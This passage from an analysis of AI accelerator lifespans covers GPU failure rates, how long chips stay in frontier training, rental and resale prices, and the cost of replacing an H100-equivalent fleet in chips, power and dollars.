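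The bigger uncertainty is how many of the 220 faults led to a discarded card, because Meta counted interruptions to training. All the chips in a large training run work in step, so a fault in one halts the rest until engineers restart the job without that chip. The faulty GPU may need only a reset or a repair, so the 9% is better read as an upper bound on the replacement rate of young H100s than as an estimate of it. The 9% can't be applied to older H100s, since 54 days is too short for wear to appear.

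Counting all 419 interruptions as GPU failures exaggerates how many chips need replacing. Almost half of the interruptions had other causes, such as software and networking, and a GPU fault does not always destroy the chip. One reader who commented on the article counted them this way and calculated that 2.56% of the GPUs failed in 54 days. Another extended that rate over three years and concluded that half of the GPUs would fail.

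The number of GPU errors can differ greatly from the number of replacements, as data from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois, show. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) examined Delta's logs from January 2022 to May 2024. The system had 848 Nvidia Ampere-generation GPUs, of which 448 were A100s and 400 were less powerful A40s. After merging repeated log entries, the researchers counted 63,253 errors.

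A single faulty GPU produced most of these errors, including 99% of the roughly 38,900 memory errors that Delta's GPUs had failed to contain. In one case the same error recurred for 17 days because nobody had noticed it and reset the GPU. Another 2,136 errors came from the small processor on each GPU that handles management tasks. When this processor stops responding, the GPU is usually unusable until staff restart the node, which took 23 hours in one incident. The GPU works again after the restart.

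Uncorrectable memory errors affected only six of the 848 GPUs. On four, the spare memory rows ran out or failed to replace faulty ones. Cui and colleagues think Delta's staff probably replaced these GPUs. Most of the errors occurred while the staff were still testing the system, as happens when weak units fail soon after installation.

If the staff replaced six cards in 855 days, the replacement rate was about 0.3% a year. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on so few cases. If faults occur at random, the 95% interval is 0.1% to 0.7%. The true rate may be higher than 0.3% because the six cards cover only memory faults. Cui and colleagues describe staff replacing GPUs that remained broken after a restart, but they do not count these cases. A developer's replacement rate may also be higher because its chips are likely to be busier than Delta's A100s, which were in use only about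 half of the time.

Delta's H100s, monitored from August 2024, had far fewer errors overall. Cui and colleagues attribute this to light use, about 20% of capacity on average. However, the 320 chips had ten uncorrectable memory errors and five failed attempts to switch to a spare memory row. The researchers found this unusual and thought it might point to a weakness in the H100's memory, but they wanted more data.

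### Spare capacity for interruptions

Faults that a restart can fix still reduce the computing power available. Cui and colleagues estimate that each GPU node in Delta was available 99.5% of the time, conservatively assuming that every error takes a node out of service. At that availability, a developer that needs one million working H100-equivalents must hold about 1,005,000. The developer buys the extra 5,000 once, and after that they add to yearly purchases only when they are retired and need replacing.

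Large training runs need many more spares. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs that all had to work at the same time. If recovery from a fault took 40 minutes, the job needed 160 spare GPUs, or 20% more. With five-minute recovery, it needed only 5% more. Faster recovery can therefore reduce the number of spares a developer needs, at least for the part of its fleet that trains large models. A developer could also find and remove its worst GPUs. On Delta, leaving out the GPUs with the most errors of each kind nearly tripled the average time between errors, from 67 to 190 hours per node.

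### The claim that chips last one to three years

Many articles state that accelerators in AI data centres survive only one to three years. The claim has a single source. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributed it to an unnamed architect at Google, who suggested using the chips less to make them last longer. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* (2026), by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, traces the article's claim to a social media post by an anonymous investor who writes as Tech Fund. The post quoted the architect as saying of heavily used GPUs, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most".

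Goedecke believes the quotation came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer analysts' questions, because Tech Fund credited similar posts to Tegus. Paid experts have a reason to sound certain. The wording ("I think") also suggests a guess rather than a measured failure rate. Later articles repeated the number without adding evidence. For example, BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* used a life of three years or less to calculate that one large data centre could wear out 300,000 GPUs in the lifetime of a gaming PC.

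The most careful defence of a short lifespan is *Lifespan of AI Chips* (2025) by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. Kshirsagar argues that chips running at 60% to 70% of capacity, which he describes as normal for AI work, suffer too much heat and electrical stress to last longer. He also argues that new designs make old chips uncompetitive even if they still work. For example, Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100.

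His evidence for the physical part comes from the same unnamed architect, and he says he is open to correction. The obsolescence argument is much stronger and does not depend on the architect, but it is about chips that still work.

Several fleets have outlasted the supposed three-year maximum. According to the life-cycle assessment of Lucie 7B, Jean Zay's GPUs are busy 85% to 94% of the time during their five to six years of intensive use, a heavier load than the one Kshirsagar considers too stressful. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use.

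A few such fleets are enough to refute the claim because it sets a maximum, but they are much weaker evidence about the average lifespan. Google has not published how many TPUs of the same age failed along the way, and Amazon could have replaced individual GPUs without retiring the servers. Goedecke also cites Summit, the Oak Ridge machine that succeeded Titan and ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. If the V100s had lasted only three years, Oak Ridge would have had to buy a second full set, and he found no sign that it did. This rules out complete turnover but is compatible with a failure rate of several per cent a year.

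Goedecke gives more precise figures for Titan. In the bottom third of its cabinets, where cooling was best, over 95% of GPUs survived for three years. Within that third, six-year survival was above 90% in the coolest positions and above 60% in the warmest, which corresponds to average losses of about 2% and 9% a year. These figures reflect good cooling and don't represent Titan's GPUs as a whole.

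Newer chips could still wear out faster. Goedecke accepts that they use more power, that AI data centres may cool them less well, and that language models may strain them more than scientific computing does. Few have been in service long enough to show whether they do. Titan's failures rose after two and a half years and peaked after three and a half, so a similar defect could go unnoticed in a fast-growing fleet, where few chips are that old.

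### Failures in the reference fleet

If the reference fleet stays the same size, yearly failure rates of 1%, 9% and 30% mean replacing 10,000, 90,000 and 300,000 failed chips a year. The developer will also retire working chips at some age, but failures reduce the number that reach it. The table assumes that chips fail at a constant rate and that the developer retires the survivors after exactly five years.

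| Yearly failure rate | Failures alone, constant size | With retirement at five years, constant size | With retirement at five years, growing 2.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200,000 | 846,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 205,000 | 856,000 |
| 9% | 90,000 | 248,000 | 932,000 |
| 30% | 300,000 | 386,000 | 1,137,000 |

If 1% of accelerators fail each year, the developer buys about 2% more chips than if none failed. At a 9% annual failure rate, it buys about a quarter more to keep the fleet at a constant size, or 10% more if the fleet is growing 2.3-fold a year. At 30%, it buys nearly twice as many to keep the fleet at a constant size.

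The most reasonable assumption for today's chips is that between 1% and 9% fail and need replacing each year. Delta's memory faults alone suggest less than 1%, but they leave out other causes of replacement and come from lightly used GPUs. The Llama 3 rate of 9% includes faults that engineers could fix without replacing the GPU. Titan's replacement cards failed at about 4% a year. A developer that assumes a 4% failure rate and retires chips after five years would buy about 221,000 H100-equivalents a year to keep the reference fleet at one million.

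Assuming a steady replacement rate leaves out the risk that many chips share a defect. If a fault like Titan's appeared in the reference fleet and the developer replaced the same proportion of its chips, it would need about 508,000 replacements within a year or two, more than twice the normal yearly total. It might also struggle to find matching parts. Nvidia stopped making the A100 in 2024, for instance, so an operator replacing failed A100s has to use spares, buy used cards or take working ones from other machines.

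## When working accelerators leave frontier work

Most accelerators that leave frontier work still function. Developers stop training their largest models on a chip when newer designs do the same work faster, with less power and fewer machines. The older chip then usually moves to inference or research experiments, where it may serve longer than it did at the frontier. A chip's frontier life is how long developers use it to train the largest models of the day, and its economic life is how long keeping it earns more than replacing it. The two affect the build rate differently.

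### Why older chips stop training the largest models

The table gives the specifications of four generations of Nvidia data-centre GPU, from *DumpsterCluster*.

| GPU | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Speed of links between GPUs (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 16 | 900 | 300 |
| A100 | 312 | 80 | 1,555 | 600 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
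| B200 | 2,250 | 192 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The B200 performs 18 times as many operations per second as the V100, so a developer would need 1.8 million V100s to match the speed of 100,000 B200s. Since a single fault halts a large training run, the V100 run would stop about 18 times as often if V100s and B200s failed at the same rate. It would also have to pass far more data between chips over slower links.

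An old accelerator's memory can limit its usefulness more than its speed does. *DumpsterCluster* describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s built by a Cambridge group. The cluster produced about as much text as 3.6 B200s when running a language model with 8 billion parameters, but only about a third as much as one B200 when running a model with 70 billion. The larger model does not fit in a V100's memory, so the group had to split it across as many as 80 GPUs, each passing its results to the next.

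Newer chips also work with shorter numbers. The B300, a later version of the B200, can run a model in a 4-bit format, which the H100 can't do efficiently. In *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, reports that a B300 using 4-bit numbers delivered 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on a large model. It attributes the gain to both the hardware and the format.

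The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improves more slowly, by a factor of about 1.34 a year, according to a 2025 study cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. At that rate, chips made 3.9 years later do about 3.1 times as much computation per watt, so a developer with a fixed power supply could roughly triple its compute by replacing all its chips.

Accelerators lose software support only after they have left frontier work. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its CUDA programming software in August 2025, eight years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 a month later, and the older K80 left the Microsoft and Google clouds after about seven years. Developers had stopped training frontier models on these chips long before support ended, so the end of support limits how long a chip can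 do other work.

### Epoch AI's measurement of frontier life

Epoch AI measured frontier life by matching its records of notable AI models with its records of chips. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it was published. A chip design's frontier life runs from its public release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it.

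Epoch AI left out consumer graphics cards. It also left out any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might still be using it. It chose seven months because, among designs from the V100 onward, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were seven months or less.

| Chip designs | Number | Median frontier life | Range |
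|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6 to 4.5 years |

Epoch AI considers the newer group the better guide. Before the V100, developers spread their largest training runs over many designs, and each design trained an average of 2.1 frontier models, compared with 9.3 for designs from the V100 onward. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* entries from mid-September to mid-November 2026 do not update the estimate.

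The median is based on five designs. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes frontier lives look slightly too long. The measurement also runs until the last developer uses a design, but the leading developers may have moved on earlier, since the tenth-largest model in the world can be much smaller than the largest.

The seven-month rule has the opposite effect, biasing the median toward a shorter frontier life. Of the 14 designs that had trained a frontier model, the rule excluded two because developers had used them recently. The Titan data had a similar problem, since an average over failed GPUs left out those still running. If developers still train frontier models on a 2022 design such as the H100, its frontier life is already about four years and will exceed the median.

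Epoch AI did not know which chips had trained 24 of 88 frontier models, which adds some uncertainty, although it judged that only nine of these cases could affect the result. It also gives the number of frontier models as 149 in its description of the method, and does not explain the difference.

Developers can use chips to train smaller models for longer than they can use them to train frontier models. When Epoch AI included all notable models, the longest life among designs from the V100 onward was 6.5 years. The median fell to 2.1 years because the wider sample includes unpopular chips that developers used only briefly.

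All these figures count from a design's release, and a developer that buys the chip later gets less frontier service from it. With a frontier life of 3.9 years, a chip bought two years after release has 1.9 years left. If its design lasts only as long as the shortest-lived of the five, it has about four months left. The delay has a large effect on the purchases that keep a million H100-equivalents in frontier work:

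| Time of purchase | Frontier service left | Yearly purchases |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 3.9 years | 256,000 |
| One year after release | 2.9 years | 345,000 |
| Two years after release | 1.9 years | 526,000 |

Buyers move to new designs quickly. In January 2026 the B300 already accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 for less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A frontier developer probably buys most of its chips within about a year of release, so three years is a reasonable round figure for how long those chips stay in frontier work.

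### The two-stage fleet

Suppose a developer wants to keep one million H100-equivalents in frontier training. Each chip spends three years in that role, then three more in inference and experiments before it is retired. A third of the frontier stock moves to other work every year, so the developer must add about 333,000 H100-equivalents a year to replace it. Three years of these older chips add up to another million H100-equivalents, which brings the whole fleet to two million.

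A developer that wanted a total of one million H100-equivalents, with the same chips, would need only 167,000 a year, but half of that fleet would be too old for frontier training. Sustaining one million that are all fit for frontier training would take twice as many a year, so a forecaster has to specify whether the million includes older chips. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, cover all the computing power each company uses. Dividing such a total by a three-year frontier life would give twice the replacement purchases needed if the chips stay in use for six years.

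Growth narrows the difference. In the next table, either the frontier stock or the whole fleet has just reached one million H100-equivalents, and every chip follows the same schedule.

| Yearly growth | Purchases for a frontier stock of one million | Older chips held as well | Purchases for a whole fleet of one million | Chips of frontier age in that fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333,000 | 1,000,000 | 167,000 | 500,000 |
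| 1.5 times | 576,000 | 296,000 | 444,000 | 771,000 |
| 2.3 times | 907,000 | 82,000 | 839,000 | 924,000 |

In a fleet that grows 2.3-fold a year, the two build rates differ by only 8%. But the developer then has few older chips for inference, only 82,000 H100-equivalents for every million at the frontier, because its fleet was much smaller three years earlier. If it needs a second million for inference and experiments, it must run most of that work on new chips, and its purchases rise from 907,000 a year to about 1.68 million. With no growth, the older chips would cover the second million.

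Developers usually move chips from training to inference, but that order may also not suit the newest models. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in early 2026 that many large models ran best on GB300 racks, which closely link 72 GPUs, while the H100 still offered some of the best performance for its price in training. A developer could then put its newest chips into inference and keep training on older ones. The two-stage model still works in that case if "frontier work" includes the inference that needs the newest chips.

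Performance gains between chip generations may shrink. The GB300 is worth eight H200s, but Epoch AI's inference index rates Nvidia's coming VR200 at only about 2.2 times the GB300, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. If later gains were also this small, older chips would be displaced from inference more slowly.

### When replacing a working chip pays

A developer with enough power and space for all its chips should keep an old one as long as its rent exceeds its running cost. Rent here means what the chip earns, or what the developer would have to pay to rent an equivalent. The running cost includes electricity, cooling, floor space and maintenance. The original purchase price doesn't matter, because the developer can't recover it by switching the chip off, but a high resale price is a reason to sell it.

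A chip can also be worth replacing even when power is plentiful. Under *CEO-DC*, a method for planning data-centre purchases (Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2025), replacement saves money if, for a fixed amount of work, buying and running the new hardware costs less than running the old. An old chip can be so inefficient that its electricity alone costs more than a new machine.

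Whether it is cheaper to keep or replace the V100 cluster depends on electricity prices and the model it runs. At US electricity prices, *DumpsterCluster* puts the cost of running the 70-billion-parameter model on the V100s at $0.20 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process). A new B200 system costs $0.18, including its purchase price spread over three years, so replacing the V100s is slightly cheaper. At Chinese prices, the V100s cost $0.07 and the new system $0.17, so keeping the V100s is cheaper. For the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping them is cheaper in both countries.

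The condition changes if the developer can't get more power, since every old chip then occupies watts that a new one could use. The old chip should stay only if it earns at least as much per watt as a new chip would after paying for itself:

(old rent − old running cost) / old power > (new rent − new running cost − new purchase cost per hour) / new power

An eight-GPU A100 server draws 6.5 kilowatts at full load, and a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the B200's generation, draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. That is about 0.81 kilowatts per A100 and, at the midpoint of the range, 1.81 per Blackwell GPU.

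Zeoli puts the A100's rent at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in September 2026 and its running cost at about $0.40 an hour, most of it for data-centre space. *Какая амортизация GPU?* gives B200 rents of $5.50 to $5.80 an hour, citing the price-data company Silicon Data. The example uses the middle of each range and assumes that data-centre costs rise in proportion to power.

*DumpsterCluster* gives a price of $75,000 for each B200 with its share of the server. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) converts a purchase price like this to an hourly cost by dividing it by the number of hours in the payback period and adding maintenance at 3% of the price per year.

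| Per GPU | A100 already owned | New B200, three-year payback | New B200, five-year payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.81 kW | 1.81 kW | 1.81 kW |
| Rent per hour | $1.30 | $5.65 | $5.65 |
| Running cost per hour | $0.40 | $1.15 | $1.15 |
| Purchase cost per hour | $0 | $2.85 | $1.71 |
| Left over per hour | $0.90 | $1.65 | $2.79 |
| Left over per hour for each kilowatt | $1.11 | $0.91 | $1.55 |

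The six-year-old A100s earn more than new B200s from the same power, and should stay, if the owner must recover the price of the new chips within three years. If the owner can count on five years at the current rent, the B200s earn more. When power is plentiful, an A100 is worth keeping at a rent of $0.40. When power is scarce, the threshold rises to about $1.14 if the new chip has three years to pay for itself and $1.66 if it has five. Current A100 rents range from below $1.14 to just under $1.66.

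The result also depends on the B200's rent staying constant for the whole payback period. If the rent falls as newer chips arrive, the A100 is worth keeping for longer. The calculation leaves out the cost of networking for the new chips and assumes that both kinds are always in use.

The example also assumes that the B200s can use the A100s' power, which is often false. Tom's Hardware notes that older data centres supply about 20 kilowatts per rack and cool their servers with air. The newest racks need liquid cooling and about six times as much power, so the owner would have to rebuild the room before its power had a better use than running the A100s.

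Owners can also get more work from a limited power supply. *The Joule Point* (2026), a study of energy use in inference, simulated a fleet that ran each job at the lowest power that still met its speed requirement. The fleet did the same work with 18% to 45% less energy. A developer short of power that saved this much could add new chips without immediately retiring old ones.

### Agents and the newest chips

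A developer that uses its chips for its own work may reach a different answer from a company that rents them out. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports how many coding agents each type of hardware could run at once at an acceptable speed. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, and replayed real sessions of up to 200 turns, in which the stored context can exceed 100,000 tokens.

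Each GB300 ran 57.5 agents and each H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The GB300 ran 61,400 agents per megawatt and the H200 ran 2,600. Nvidia attributes the gain to the links that join 72 GPUs into one unit. At these rates, one GB300 replaces 41 H200s. Running those H200s would cost about $16 an hour if each costs as much to run as Zeoli assumes for an H100. Even if a GB300 cost twice as much as a B200, its purchase price spread over three years plus its running costs would come to about $7 an hour. For this work, replacing the H200s would save money even if power were plentiful.

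The test probably overstates the gap. Nvidia tuned the GB300 for it, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and expects the H200 could do better. The power figures cover only the GPU and its memory, not the rest of the server or the cooling. The test also used only one model, which was very large.

Customers value the H200 far more than this test suggests. In September 2026 a Chinese company looking to rent H200 servers had budgeted up to 134,000 yuan per server a month, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. If each server has eight GPUs, that is about $3.20 per GPU-hour. At that rate, 41 H200s would rent for about $130 an hour, far more than the GB300 that could do their work in the test. Customers evidently have other uses for H200s, or can't get enough GB300s. A developer should therefore move its agents to GB300s and let others use its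 H200s. The H200s would then leave its fleet without reducing the world's total.

### Rental prices since 2023

Rents show how fast chips lose their economic value, because customers pay for what a chip can do now. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent in the summer of 2023, according to Zeoli. SemiAnalysis's spot index, which covers short-term rentals, was $4.77 in mid-2024 and $3.60 in early 2025. One-year contract prices hit their low of $1.70 in October 2025.

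H100 rents then rose, with one-year contracts reaching $2.35 by March 2026 and a spot index standing at $2.75 in mid-September. Most analysts had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis. Demand grew faster than supply, mostly because of AI agents and the generation of images and video. Rising memory prices also made new servers more expensive, and some operators delayed or cancelled their orders. By March, customers had already booked all capacity due to come online before August or September.

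Amazon launched the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and its rent has since fallen by about 18% a year to $1.30, which is still about three times its running cost. The newer H100's lowest contract price was more than four times the $0.40 an hour that Zeoli estimates it costs to run. On these figures, an owner with spare power had no reason to switch off either chip.

Owners still rent out older accelerators. In 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the share of A100s on offer that customers rented rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026, even though the number on offer rose by 13%. The spot price rose by 20% over the same months.

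Ornn Data also estimates that a five-year A100 contract costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month contract, compared with 44% to 60% for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. This suggests the market expects the A100's rent, which has already fallen a long way, to fall more slowly than the others. The figures are analysts' estimates rather than prices anyone has offered, and Ornn Data sells price data.

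### Resale prices

Used chips have lost much more of their value. *DumpsterCluster* collected online auction prices and found that a 16 GB V100, worth $10,000 at launch in 2018, sold for about $60 in March 2026. A 40 GB A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. The paper's fitted price curves fall faster as the chips get older. The early part of each curve is uncertain because there were few prices from the first three or four years, when data centres still had most of the chips.

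Resale prices look low relative to rents, but they are a poor measure of how long a developer that already has data-centre space should keep its chips. An 80 GB A100 sold for about $5,800, which it would earn back in about nine months if fully rented at $0.90 an hour after running costs. A buyer also needs a server, network equipment, powered space and customers, and few people have the spare data-centre capacity to make good use of a cheap A100.

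In China, purchase and rental prices suggest a longer useful life for the H100. SMM, a Chinese market-data company, reported a quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in September 2026, when such a server rented for up to 85,000 yuan a month. Even at the highest rent, a buyer would need 40 months to recover the purchase price, before running costs, and so would have to expect the H100 to earn well for more than three years. SMM cautions that a single quote does not establish a market price.

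### Why the price series disagree

Published rents for the same chip can differ by a factor of two, mainly because some sources record contracts, others short-term rentals, and others list prices.

| Source | Kind of price | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Survey of one-year contracts | $1.70 in October 2025, $2.35 in March 2026 |
| Silicon Data | Rental index | $2.10 in December 2025, $2.64 in late May 2026 |
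| Ornn Data | Spot index | $2.63 in late May 2026 |
| Nebius, a cloud company | List price for short-term use | $3.85 until September 2026, $4.50 from October |

List prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay. Most customers rent on contracts of six months or more at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis explains that providers change list prices only occasionally, when their chips are nearly all rented or standing idle. The Nebius prices come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The new price is more than 60% above the mid-September spot price.

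The Silicon Data and Ornn indexes showed almost the same price in late May, but Silicon Data's had risen steadily while Ornn's had risen to about $3.20 and then fallen, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to one of them. The two indexes could therefore give very different price changes between the same two dates.

Silicon Data and Ornn disagree much more about the B200. According to Silicon Data, its rent rose from just under $5 in January 2026 to between $5.50 and $5.80, an increase of less than a quarter. Ornn's data show a 120% increase between January and October, as reported by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and described in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. One possible reason for the difference is that Silicon Data's index gives more weight to list prices, which respond slowly. The rent level seems more certain than its growth rate,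 since a separate median of posted prices for recent chips was $5.45 in November.

That median comes from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), which covers 17 types of GPU at 75 providers. Its median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while H100 rents fell sharply and then partly recovered. The group also includes chips cheaper than the H100, and Sarı uses whatever listings exist each month, so the median can change because providers list different chips. SemiAnalysis designed its own index to avoid such jumps, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

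Some of the confusion comes from reporting. Asianet Newsable reports that rents have risen 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100 since January, and that rents were 9% to 143% higher than if they had fallen in a straight line over six years. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian account of the same data, gives the increases since January as 143% for the H200 and 9% for the A100. These figures are probably the gaps above the straight-line level, misreported as increases. In both accounts, rents rose during the year for every chip covered, including the A100.

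### Fast turnover or long use

Kshirsagar, who cites obsolescence as one reason for short chip lives, makes the most detailed case for fast turnover in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Nvidia argues that moving chips from training to inference and then to general scientific computing supports their value. Kshirsagar replies that there are too few buyers for these later uses to absorb what the largest companies discard. Nvidia's data-centre sales exceeded $115 billion a year when he wrote, and most businesses rent AI services instead of running their own hardware.

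He also argues that a new generation every 12 to 18 months pushes down the value of old chips before the market has absorbed them. He compares this to the used-car market, where Tesla's price cuts on new cars lowered the value of its used cars by 25% to 30% a year. He adds that if power is scarce, providers will remove old chips that earn less per kilowatt.

Kshirsagar tested his argument against rents in December 2025, which were $2.10 an hour for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100, and concluded that they had fallen to little more than running costs. But Zeoli estimated that an A100 costs $0.40 an hour to run, which would leave its owner more than two-thirds of the rent. Rents also rose the following year, although Kshirsagar's argument implied that they would fall. His reasoning still applies if supply overtakes demand, which did not happen in 2026.

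A growing gap between the rents of new and old chips would support the case for fast turnover. In April 2026, the investor Tunguz noted that the newer B200 rented for $1.80 an hour more than the H200, and took the widening gap as a sign that older chips were losing value. By October, however, H200 rents had risen by a larger percentage since January than B200 rents, so the older chip had become more expensive relative to the newer one.

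Better software is one argument for keeping accelerators in use longer. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports an estimate by the research firm Alpine Macro that software improvements have made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Alpine Macro also expects inference to grow faster than training, and argues that a larger number of old chips can often replace a smaller number of new ones. Some customers also need the high-precision arithmetic that chipmakers have cut back in recent AI chips, according to *AWS*, a ServerNews report on remarks by the head of Amazon's cloud business.

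Old chips can be the cheapest option for some models. Ornn Data calculated the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open model that uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, on rented GPUs. At full use, a million output tokens cost $0.12 on an A100, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. The A100 and H100 figures come from different test set-ups, so the exact ratio between them is uncertain. For a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token, the B200 was clearly cheapest, at $0.16 against an estimated $0.28 for the A100.

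These results fit the tests on agents and the V100 cluster. Old chips compete well on models that need little memory and computation per token, and badly on very large models with long contexts. A developer that serves mostly frontier models is therefore likely to replace its chips sooner than a cloud company with many kinds of customers. Cloud companies have kept their A100s, which shows that the chips can earn money for six years or more, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic would want to keep them that long. CoreWeave and Amazon also have an interest in persuading investors that old chips hold their value.

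The 2026 rents come from a shortage. Customers who can't get new chips pay well for old ones, and owners who would otherwise replace their A100s have to wait. SemiAnalysis says future rents will depend on how much GB300 capacity comes online. An economic life of six years or more is therefore a reasonable assumption while supply stays tight, but an optimistic one if supply loosens.

The dispute over how long chips stay useful matters for a developer's total purchases, but not for the number it must buy for frontier work. A developer that needs a constant million H100-equivalents at the frontier, and uses each chip there for three years, must buy 333,000 a year. If it also needs a million for other work, its older chips can supply them as long as they stay useful for six years in total. If chips were worthless after three years, the developer would have to buy new ones for that work too, which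 would double its purchases to 667,000 a year.

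## Replacement counted in chips, watts and dollars

A developer that retires a million three-year-old H100s can replace their computing power with fewer than 500,000 new chips. If chips last three years, the reference fleet needs 333,000 H100-equivalents of replacements every year, but providing that computing power takes fewer chips, less electricity and less money over time.

### The falling price of computing power

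Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, replacing computing power after three years costs 1/1.49³, or 30%, of the original price. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that chips improve more slowly, by a factor of 1.35 a year. If performance per dollar rises at that rate, replacement after three years costs 41% of the original price.

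A developer whose chips last three years therefore spends about 14% of the fleet's original cost each year on replacements if prices fall at the slower rate (a third of 41%), and about 10% if they fall at Epoch AI's rate. If prices never fell, it would spend 33%. Longer chip lives lower the annual cost further, because prices have more time to fall.

| Yearly rise in performance per dollar | Cost of replacement after 3 years | Yearly cost, 3-year life | Cost of replacement after 5 years | Yearly cost, 5-year life |
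|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% | 100% | 20% |
| 1.35 times | 41% | 14% | 22% | 4.5% |
| 1.49 times | 30% | 10% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 1.66 times | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1.6% |

Original cost here means the price of the whole fleet one service life earlier. A real fleet contains chips of several ages, and the developer paid less for the newer ones. At Epoch AI's rate and with a three-year life, a year's replacements cost about 14% of what the developer actually paid for its fleet. At the slower rate, they cost about 18%.

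The 49% is an average of uneven yearly gains. Chips bought in 2024 gave only 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, but chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. A reasonable range for the cost of replacement after three years is therefore 30% to 41% of the original price. An older analysis, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found slower progress for the top GPUs, whose performance per dollar doubled every 2.95 years. At that rate, replacement after three years would cost 49% of the original price.

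Epoch AI also adjusts for inflation. In ordinary dollars the rise is 45% a year, and replacement after three years costs 33%.

Developers that design their own chips can pay much less for the same performance. In the last quarter of 2025, a dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance in Google's TPU v6e as in Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay the margins of the cloud companies they rent from.

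### Chips and watts

The computing performance of leading AI chips doubles every 2.3 years, or rises about 35% a year, according to Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Their energy efficiency rises about 40% a year, as Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Rahman gives the H100's efficiency as up to 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt, so a million H100s draw about 710 megawatts, not counting servers and cooling.

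The next table converts the reference fleet at these rates, assuming the fleet consists of H100s bought in 2023 for $30,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for that year.

| Quantity | Fleet of H100s bought in 2023 | Same computing power three years later | One year's replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 333,000 |
| Number of chips | 1,000,000 | 405,000 | 135,000 |
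| Power drawn by the chips | 710 MW | 260 MW | 86 MW |
| Price of the chips | $30 billion | $9.1 billion | $3.0 billion |

Few developers would leave the other 450 megawatts idle. If the developer fills its power supply with new chips, its compute rises 2.7-fold in three years, but replacement costs much more. Performance per watt rises about as fast as performance per dollar, so a megawatt of new chips costs about as much as a megawatt of old ones did. After three years, the cost ranges from 112% of the old cost, if performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.35 a year, to 83%, if it rises by a factor of 1.49.

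The developer must spend 10% to 14% of the fleet's original price each year to keep the same computing power. Keeping the same data centre full costs 28% to 37% of that price each year, and its computing power then grows by 40% a year.

The share of a growing developer's purchases that appears to be replacement also depends on the unit. The next table assumes a fleet that grows 2.3-fold a year and chips that serve exactly three years.

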